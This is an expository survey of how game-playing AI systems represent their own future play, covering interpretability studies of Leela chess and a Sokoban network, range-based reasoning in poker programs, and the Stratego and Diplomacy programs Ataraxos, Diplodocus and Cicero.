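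### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the network's limit, since patching its target square had a small effect and a probe for the move did only slightly better than on a random network.

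In some puzzles, the attention head L12H12 brings information back from the fifth or seventh move instead of the third. It matters most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in the rest. Both heads' behaviour depends largely on the pattern of squares the pieces move to, such as a capture on the square just entered. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

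Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela's move probabilities were split between two first moves. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares where the two lines lead. The evidence is thin because the four groups of puzzles Cruz reports results for contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Probes can read the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching the activations at those moves' squares has little direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may treat its own moves specially, but Jenner and colleagues offer two more ordinary explanations: the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

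### Correct moves that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues examined its failures by converting the activations after each layer into a policy, as though the network ended there. In many failures, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but a later layer demoted it. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters similar to those that yielded 23,601 solved puzzles.

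In one example, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. Two layers before the end, the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 61.5 percent. In the final output, that falls to 28.7 percent, and another queen capture, which loses, gets 63.7 percent.

The look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles too. Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect, and a probe finds that square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. The last layers appear to override the result because they are biased toward safe play. Of these puzzles, 87 percent involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

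To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The steered network also solved 34 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the gain must therefore come from playing more boldly in positions where bold play works, not just from recovering answers the network had already found.

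### Does the network ignore its own judgement?

Leela's value function seems to favor a different move from its policy in these puzzles. In 97.0 percent of them, the value function gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the example above, it gives the player a 100 percent chance of winning after the queen sacrifice and 0.3 percent after the capture.

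But those evaluations come from separate runs of the network, on positions after the move. In the forgotten puzzles themselves, the value function gives the player only a 21.6 percent chance of winning on average, which rises to 75.6 percent after the correct move. So when the network chooses its move, it has not computed the favourable evaluation that it supposedly ignores, and it could do so only by running again on the resulting position.

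Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that Leela uses to generate training data. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. The search applies the value function to positions further down the line, and the correct move gets a higher value than the alternatives, so the search doesn't need to represent that the policy is too cautious about sacrifices.

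Using the earlier layers' answers in every position would not help the network either. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between policies taken from different depths, in which the policy from the second-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. A rule for when to use the earlier answer could help, but it would have to identify the positions where the last layer makes the answer worse, which would amount to estimating the network's own accuracy. The full engine gets most of the benefit without such a rule by using more computation.

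### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The studies below use levels with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations over from one step to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It learned by trial and error, with a small penalty for each step and rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level. Nobody gave it a search procedure or a model of the game. It is capable but not superhuman, and it fails many levels of medium difficulty.

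In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The correct labels came from what the network went on to do. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the raw board. The activation probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid.

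*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used similar probes on harder levels. One probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

Both groups edited these plans to test whether the network follows them. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and edited the start of the plan to point towards the long one. The network normally takes the short route, but after these edits it usually took the long one.

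A later study looked inside the network without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels store the plan. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Editing these channels directly worked better than editing through probes:

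| Study | What the researchers edited | How often behaviour changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Player's route, in specially built levels | 90–99%, depending on the layer |
| Bush and colleagues | Box's route, in specially built levels | 56–81%, depending on the layer |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Next push of a box, through a probe | 49% on average; 83% if any workable alternative direction counts |
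| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Player's next step, through a probe | 7% on average; 21% if any workable alternative direction counts |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Channels for box movement | 86% for any alternative direction |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Channels for player movement | 53% for any alternative direction |

As a control, Bush and colleagues made edits of similar size with random probes. These succeeded in 28 to 34 percent of levels for the player's route and 4 to 32 percent for the box's. In the other two studies, edits to the player's steps have less effect, partly because the plan for the boxes takes priority. The player's channels matter only when the player is walking without pushing a box.

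Performance also depends on the plan. In the 2025 study, erasing what the plan channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. There are more plan channels than other channels, but erasing only as many plan channels as there are other channels still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

The channels also show that the network builds a plan by marking short path segments next to the boxes and targets, then extending them square by square until they meet. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism for choosing between plans and doubted that the network searched at all. The 2025 study found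 such a mechanism, and found it again in four separately trained networks.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban network's plans improve when researchers give it thinking steps, in which it runs on the same board without acting. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The improvement was largest on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, its failed attempts without them put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

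The network also gains computing time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and it keeps computing as it walks, though the extra steps lower its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting in the first five steps.

Several experiments suggest that the purpose is to gain computing time:

- The plan is worse when a cycle starts than at the same point in other games. Its score, which combines missed moves and false ones, is 51 out of 100 compared with 68. During a cycle it improves by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise.
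- Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removes about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
- They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The cheaper standing still was, the more it replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

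Some cycles are probably accidents, since the plan doesn't improve unusually fast in all of them.

Circling is a learned form of metareasoning. The board alone can't trigger it, because six thinking steps leave the board unchanged but remove most of the early cycles. Those steps change the network's activations, including how complete its plan is. Information about the state of the network's computation therefore affects its behaviour, which meets the definition of the simplest kind of self-model. This information is specific to the solver, because a faster network facing the same level would have less need to wait.

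This does not show that the network represents its need for more time. Training could have produced a simpler rule, such as walking away from the boxes while no path is strong enough. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the benefit of thinking time did not track how many positions a standard search algorithm has to examine in a level. The network may therefore respond to the state of its plan without estimating how much more thought the level requires.

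### "The move I will make" or "the best move here"?

Suppose a probe decodes "rook to h4" from Leela's activations. The activations may represent a forecast of the network's own next move, or they may represent the fact that the rook move will be best after the pawn captures. Only the forecast would be a self-model. Stronger networks play the best move more often, so the two differ less often.

The 92 percent accurate probe can't distinguish Leela's own future move from the best move. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela gives the best move a probability of at least 50 percent at each of the player's turns, so the two moves were always the same. Patching and ablation in those puzzles show that Leela's choice depends on information about the future move, but not whether Leela represents it as its own move or as the best one.

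In forgotten puzzles, the third move of the winning line is in the activations even though Leela is about to play a different first move. The winning line will probably never occur, so that information can't be a forecast of the actual game. It could still be a forecast of what Leela would play if someone made the first move for it, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela would then continue correctly. Their probes tested only for the winning line, so the activations may also contain a continuation of the move that Leela does play.

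The Sokoban probes are better suited to the question because Bush and colleagues trained them on what the network did, whether or not it was best. The plans they decode often contain mistakes. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to the other side, but it dropped this plan after a little more computation. A record of the best route would not have included that push. The network also follows plans that researchers have edited to make them worse, which is further evidence that the plans represent its own future moves rather than the best ones.

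These results show that the probes don't read only correct facts about the level, but they could still be reading the network's estimate of the best route. Such an estimate can be mistaken, and editing it would also change behaviour. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, as one would expect if it kept re-estimating the best route. However, they suggest this happened because they had changed the activations at only one square, which left the rest of the old plan in place.

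Ties between equally good routes most clearly separate a representation of what the network will do from a representation of what is best. The 2025 study used a level in which a box could reach its target by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other, and the network took the route that remained active. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active. Since neither route was better, the remaining activation shows which one the network will take. The same channels seem to evaluate the options at first and later record the decision. Taufeeque and colleagues liken them to a value function, except that they do not register how long a route is. The network tends to choose whichever route connects first.

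Even this kind of forecast doesn't identify the future moves as the network's own. The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, with the board turned so that the side to move is always in the same place. It therefore computes the same third move whether it is playing the game itself or analyzing one between two strangers. Sokoban has only one player, so the network has no other player's moves to distinguish from its own. Bush and colleagues found that the network still formed plans for the boxes when they removed the player from the level.

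An experiment on Leela could test more directly whether its network forecasts its own play, using the forgotten puzzles:

1. Train a probe for the third move on ordinary positions, where Leela's move and the best move coincide.
2. Find positions one turn before a forgotten puzzle, where Leela's preferred move and a forced reply lead into it. The best third move is then the one Leela will discard, often a sacrifice, and its actual third move will be something else.
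3. Apply the probe to these earlier positions without retraining it.

If the probe reads the sacrifice, the network represents good chess. If it reads the move Leela will play, that could be a forecast of Leela's own behaviour or a mistake any network would make that far ahead. Repeating the test on a second network that does find the sacrifice would help distinguish the two. Forecasts of their own play should differ between the networks in the same way their moves do.

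Patching could then show whether the forecast affects Leela's choice of move. The researchers would replace the activations for Leela's mistaken third move with those for the sacrifice and see whether Leela became more likely to enter the line. If it did, its current choice would depend on how well it was going to play later, as it should when a program may be unable to finish a combination it starts.

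## Poker programs that reason about how their own play looks to opponents

A chess network can compute the same move for any player because the board shows all the relevant information. In poker, each player has private cards, and opponents try to infer them from the betting. How much a bet reveals depends on how the player bets with other hands. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents will fold whenever that player bets. A poker program that chooses its bets by search therefore has to maintain the fourth kind of self-model, a model of its own policy and what an opponent could learn from it.

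### When to bluff

Suppose two players are in the last round of betting, with a pot of 1. The first holds either the best possible hand or the worst, with equal probability, and may bet 1 or check (decline to bet). The second holds a middling hand. If the first player bets, the second can call (match the bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent should fold to every bet. The bettor then wins 1 with the best hand and nothing with the worst, an average of 0.5. If the bettor bets with every hand, the opponent should always call. The bettor then wins 2 with the best hand (the pot and the call) and loses 1 with the worst, which also averages 0.5.

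The best policy lies between these. A caller risks 1 to win 2, so calling breaks even when a third of bets are bluffs. Because the bettor always bets the best hand, it reaches that fraction by bluffing with half of its worst hands. The opponent should call half the time, so that a bluff wins 1 as often as it loses 1. The best hand then earns 1 or 2 with equal chance, or 1.5 on average, and the worst hand averages 0, so the bettor averages 0.75 overall.

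These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats.

A player's range is the probability of each hand that player could hold, given how they have acted. Before the bet, the bettor's range is 50 percent best and 50 percent worst. If the bettor always bets the best hand and bluffs with half of the worst, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the best hand after a bet:

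(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A bettor's range is the probability that an opponent who knew the bettor's policy would assign to each hand the bettor might hold. The range does not describe the bettor's own uncertainty, because the bettor can see its cards.

| Share of worst hands bluffed | Chance that a bet means the best hand | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
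| None | 100% | Fold | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 80% | Fold | 0.625 |
| Half | 67% | Either | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 57% | Call | 0.625 |
| All | 50% | Call | 0.5 |

The pot and the bet size are the same in every row, but betting the best hand earns 1 in the top two rows and 2 in the bottom two, because the value of the bet depends on what the bettor would have done with the other hand.

The range also affects later decisions. Suppose the opponent calls and the bettor unexpectedly can bet again before they compare hands, this time 3 into a pot of 3. Bluffs should still make up a third of bets. The worst hand already makes up a third of the bettor's range, so the bettor should now bet every hand and will earn 3 on average. A program that ignored its first bet would treat its range as 50–50 and bluff with only half of its worst hands, so only a fifth of its bets would be bluffs. An opponent who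 worked this out would always fold, and the program would earn only 2.5 on average.

Chess programs search by giving each future position a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call this method "fundamentally broken" for games with hidden information. Their example is rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0. A search that looks one move ahead rates them equal, so it might always choose rock, and the opponent could then switch to paper. Fixed values fail here because the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it.

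### Learning the balance through self-play

Strong poker programs usually find a good balance with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. After each simulated hand, the program works out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done against the opponent's current strategy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and chooses actions with higher regret more often.

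In the example above, a bettor who never bluffs teaches the opponent to fold, which makes bluffing profitable. Once the bettor bluffs too much, the opponent learns to call. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages approach the equilibrium, as they do in every two-player zero-sum game.

A program can run CFR in advance, store the resulting strategy and look up its actions during play. This approach essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size, in 2015. The no-limit version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so early programs grouped similar hands and bets until only about 10¹⁴ situations remained. This simplification made them easy to exploit. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites tests in which four such programs could each lose more than 300 big blinds (the forced bets that set the stakes) per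 100 hands, while a player who folded every hand would lose 75.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, computes its strategy during play. Between decisions it keeps two lists. One is its own range. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, how much the opponent could expect to win after reaching this point with that hand. DeepStack proceeds as follows:

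1. At the start, it gives every two-card hand the same probability in its range.
2. When it has to act, it uses CFR to compute a strategy for every hand it could hold, not only the one it has. It looks no further than the end of the betting round, where a neural network estimates what each hand is worth. The network's inputs include both players' ranges, because the values depend on them.
3. It picks an action for its actual hand, using the probabilities it has just computed, and discards the strategy.
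4. It updates its own range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's expected winnings with the newly computed ones. When a new public card appears, it removes the hands that card makes impossible.

The second list keeps the strategy consistent from one decision to the next. Each new strategy must keep what each of the opponent's possible hands can win within the limit on the list, or the opponent could profit by steering the game to that point.

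DeepStack changes neither list after the opponent acts, and it never stores the opponent's range. It therefore keeps a model of how its own betting looks to the opponent, but no running estimate of the opponent's cards.

Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on DeepStack's exploitability, which is how much more it could lose to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium player would. If the network's error is below ε and each decision uses T rounds of CFR, exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term. The proof does not cover the version that played people, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

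In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. Eleven completed the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exploitation method that had defeated the four earlier programs failed to exploit DeepStack, losing by more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, also played two-player no-limit hold'em. It used a precomputed strategy early in each hand, then near the end re-solved the rest of the game with a method similar to DeepStack's. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Fortune (2019).

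Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus plays the more common six-player game. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game through self-play in eight days on one server, for about $144. It mostly follows this strategy in the first betting round and searches for a better one in later rounds. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the paper, explains that Pluribus tracks the probability that it would have reached the current situation with each possible hand. It calculates what it would do with each hand and balances these actions so that they reveal little about its cards, before acting on the hand it actually holds. Chris Ferguson, a former World Series of Poker champion who lost to Pluribus, said it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand."

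Pluribus also accounts for players changing their strategies later. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it considers five ways that each player, including itself, might play the rest of the hand beyond the point where its search stops. But Pluribus does not learn from the people it plays, and its overall strategy stays fixed. Its method also does not guarantee an equilibrium in a game with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's evidence that it is stronger than top professionals comes from its results.

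In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown says Pluribus "knows" that if it bets only good hands, an opponent will fold. When the program bluffs less in its calculations, the simulated opponents do better by folding, which raises the value of bluffing, so it does not need to store the opponent's reaction as a fact.

### ReBeL and public belief states

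Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, adapted AlphaZero's combination of self-play and search to poker. Their program, ReBeL, replaces the ordinary game state with a public belief state, which consists of everything all players can see and each player's range.

"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" explains the idea with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Both players hear the announcements, so they can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card. The state includes these 104 probabilities, and a move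 is a list of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

This game has no private information, and Brown and colleagues show that it is strategically the same as the original. In two-player zero-sum games, each public belief state has a fixed value, so a program can search from such states and train a value function on them.

ReBeL's training assumes that all policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This assumption holds in self-play, but not against a person, who does not announce a policy. Computing a good strategy for the opponent and replying as though the opponent had used it can make the program exploitable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win involving scissors counts double, the best strategy is 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. If the program's estimate for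 its opponent is slightly off, with 40.01 percent rock and 39.99 percent paper, its best reply is always paper, and an opponent who expected this would play scissors.

ReBeL picks one iteration of its counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) calculation at random and acts as if all players were using the strategies from that iteration. Its play in any one case may be unbalanced, but Brown and colleagues proved that it approximates an equilibrium on average, even without access to the opponent's policy.

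Their test opponent was Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus. The table gives the margins of the three two-player programs, in big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals regard a margin of 5 as sizable.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 48.6 | under 2.5 |
| Libratus | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
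| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 16.5 | 6.9 |

DeepStack faced a broader group of players, most of whom did not finish their matches, so its larger margin does not show that it was the strongest program.

### Fog-of-war chess without common knowledge

In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game.

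Poker programs rely on listing every deal consistent with common knowledge. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards. The equivalent set in fog-of-war chess can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions. Some of these are connected to the real position only through long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. Zhang and Sandholm give an example with nine levels.

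Obscuro does not list this set. Between moves, it stores every position consistent with its observations (about 17,000 on average), part of the game tree from its previous search, and the strategies computed for both sides in that search. On its next turn, it adds a sample of possible positions to the old tree. It drops a position if it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium and extending the tree, using Stockfish to evaluate new positions.

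The tree can still contain positions that Obscuro knows are not the real one, if the opponent might think they are possible. Obscuro plans moves for these positions too, as Pluribus does for hands it does not hold, which lets it bluff. In one game Obscuro played against itself, White captured on a defended square with an unprotected bishop. Black could not see where the white queen was, and recapturing would have risked Black's own queen if the white queen had been protecting the bishop.

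For positions other than the current one, an earlier method kept the strategy that the previous search had computed. Obscuro revises that strategy along with the rest, and it scored 58 percent over 1,000 games against a version that did not. This suggests that an up-to-date account of what the program would do in those other positions helps, although both versions had some account of it.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength, and beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

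### Stratego without a running range

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type normally stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 two-card poker hands, so a program can't store a probability for each. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built Ataraxos to play Stratego without keeping a running range, meaning an updated probability for each arrangement (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025).

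Ataraxos learns to arrange and move its pieces through self-play. A separate belief network then trains on its games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of those pieces, and for each candidate move it simulates play with its own move network on both sides. It then shifts probability towards the moves that led to better positions, while staying close to the move network's original probabilities.

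The belief network has only ever seen Ataraxos's own play, so it interprets the opponent's moves as if Ataraxos had made them. As in AlphaZero, knowledge of the program's own policy serves as a model of the opponent. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of changing parts of the search:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2148 |
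| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

Replacing the learned beliefs lowered Ataraxos's rating by about 70 points, though the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap slightly. Removing the penalty lowered it far more. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then finds moves that work only against the quirks of the move network and fail against other opponents. A model of its own play helps Ataraxos predict an opponent, but exploiting that model too precisely makes it much weaker.

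Ataraxos does have some information about how its own pieces look to the opponent. One group of inputs to its move network gives the probability, from the opponent's point of view, that each of its pieces is of a given type. This calculation assumes that Ataraxos arranged and moved its pieces at random, so it ignores the program's actual policy. Other inputs record which of its pieces have moved, threatened an enemy piece or retreated from one. The network has to learn what an opponent would conclude from them.

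In 2025, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Training cost less than $8,000. The research appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

### How much depends on the self-model

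Of the solvers discussed so far, DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL have the most explicit self-models. Each stores the probability of every hand it could hold, derives those probabilities from its own policy, and uses them to choose its next action. Without them, its search would solve a different problem, as in the example of the program that kept no record of its first bet. Resetting DeepStack's probabilities before every decision would show how much worse it plays real poker without them.

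This way of playing poker requires the range, but a program that looks up its actions in a complete precomputed strategy doesn't need one during play, because the strategy already contains the right bluffing frequencies. The self-play that produced the strategy had to take account of the player's own policy, but the finished program only stores the result. A table of the complete strategy is practical for limit hold'em but far too large for the no-limit game.

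A neural network can replace the table. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, Sokota and colleagues first tested their move network without search. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, though it beat the top player by only 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. Nobody gave it an explicit model of its own policy. MIT News reported in 2026 that general-purpose training methods sometimes beat methods based on game theory in games with hidden information. These networks may have learned something like a range, and researchers could use probes to look for one.

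A program's model of its own play need not be exact either. After computing a strategy, Obscuro reduces the randomness by choosing only among the one to three most probable moves, so the strategy it carries forward to the next turn only approximates how it actually plays. Yet it scored 70 percent over 1,000 games against a version that randomised more freely.

### Is it a model of the program or of a player?

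A range that is accurate for one policy would mislead a player who uses another. After the same bet, the chance of holding the best hand is 100 percent for a player who never bluffs, 67 percent for one who bluffs with half of the worst hands, and 50 percent for one who always bets. Calculating a range therefore requires the player's policy as well as the cards and bets, whereas a SAT solver's variable scores or AlphaFold's confidence scores may be largely about the problem.

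One objection is that a range belongs to a player in a symmetric game, and nothing identifies that player as this program. ReBeL supports the objection because its public belief state contains a range for each player, and it computes both in the same way. It would compute the same two ranges if it analysed a hand between two strangers who used its strategy.

DeepStack is less symmetric. It keeps its own range but not its opponent's, because it has just computed its own strategy and has no access to its opponent's. In that sense, DeepStack distinguishes itself from its opponent. But if another program took over DeepStack's seat halfway through a hand, it would need DeepStack's range, because that is what the betting so far has revealed. The new program's own range would be wrong, since it would have bet differently. The range describes whoever made the earlier bets in that seat, and DeepStack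 doesn't need to represent that a program made them, or that the same program is now running.

These models also assume an idealised opponent who knows the program's policy. A range is what that opponent would infer about the program's hand, and a human may infer something else. A nervous player might take every large bet for a strong hand, but DeepStack's range would stay the same. None of these programs tries to learn what its actual opponent believes about it. This protects them from opponents who fake a weakness and then change strategy, but they also win less from weak players than they could.

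The objection shows that a range is not a self-concept, though it is still a self-model. Ranges also complicate the reply that superhuman programs succeed only because the problems they solve don't include the solver. Two-player poker is a closed domain, because one can state its rules and equilibrium strategies without mentioning any particular program. But a program that searches for its next bet needs a model of its own policy, because its opponent is trying to infer its cards from its bets.

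## Diplomacy programs and problems whose answer changes how others act

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. It has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. A good move in Diplomacy often needs another player's help, and whether that player helps depends on what they expect in return.

In Diplomacy, each of seven players controls a European power on a map of 75 regions. 34 of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. On each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Their agreements are not binding. A unit can hold its region, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. When equal forces contest a region, usually nobody moves, so a player makes little progress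 alone. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player holds. The average score is one seventh, or about 14 percent.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

Self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this guarantee fails when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. Many conventions for cooperating can work, and people use only a few of them. For example, a program that learned to negotiate by playing only with copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English.

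The problem remains in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players send no messages and can signal only through their orders. DORA, an earlier program, learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman at a two-player version but played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from a network that imitated people helped only somewhat, because further self-play made the program's moves less humanlike.

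DORA could predict its own kind of play well, but it did not know how people would interpret its moves. Its failure therefore does not show that it needed to know more about itself.

### piKL and Diplodocus

A method called piKL keeps a program's play close to human conventions while still improving on it. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximise:

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected score, and τ is the anchor policy, a network trained to imitate people. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. In the simplest version, the program repeatedly gives each action a a probability proportional to:

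τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the action's average value against the policies computed so far for the other players. The program averages the results over many rounds, and the policies approach an equilibrium of the modified game.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 percent of the time and an unusual one 10 percent of the time, but the unusual move is worth 0.25 and the familiar one 0.20. With λ = 0.1, piKL plays the unusual move about 15 percent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it plays it 94 percent of the time, and as λ gets smaller, that figure approaches 100 percent.

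Diplodocus, a no-press program from Meta, predicts each turn by assuming that every player, itself included, has a λ drawn at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the opening turn, when it stays closer to human play. In the example, the others would expect the unusual move about 77 percent of the time, while Diplodocus would always play it. The program therefore separates what others expect of it from what it will do. Poker ranges don't make this distinction, because they are calculated for an opponent who knows the poker program's policy.

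Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranks are based on Elo ratings and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
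| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, further from human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To beat players who imitate people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. BRBot trained against opponents who followed the imitation policy regardless of their payoff, and it still came sixth. The larger gap is between DORA and the programs that had learned from human games. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from modeling people rather than from modeling how people see the program.

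*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of Diplodocus's play by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's next Diplomacy program. In one game Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into a home supply centre of Zijlstra's Austria, which players often regard as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no support. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and began to cooperate. He left some positions exposed, and Diplodocus attacked them. The program searches only one turn ahead, so it probably did not plan this sequence as a deception. Training against human-like players could have taught it that such support orders tend to lead to good positions.

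### How Cicero chooses a move and writes a message

Cicero plays the full game, with conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a cycle that runs throughout each negotiation:

1. Predict. A model trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversations and estimates what people would do. These estimates are the anchor for piKL, which predicts each of the other six players separately, because each conversation is private.
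2. Choose a move. Cicero picks the action with the highest value of u + 0.003 · log τ. The second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has said, but it is small enough that a clearly better move wins.
3. Choose a request. Among the moves that the recipient of the next message is reasonably likely to make, Cicero picks the one that helps Cicero most. This move and Cicero's own form the message's intent.
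4. Write. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. It learned from nearly 13 million messages in human games, which the researchers had labelled with the moves each message implied.
5. Filter. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and further checks reject messages that contradict the plan or would help an opponent.
6. Replan. Cicero repeats the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it plays its latest intended move.

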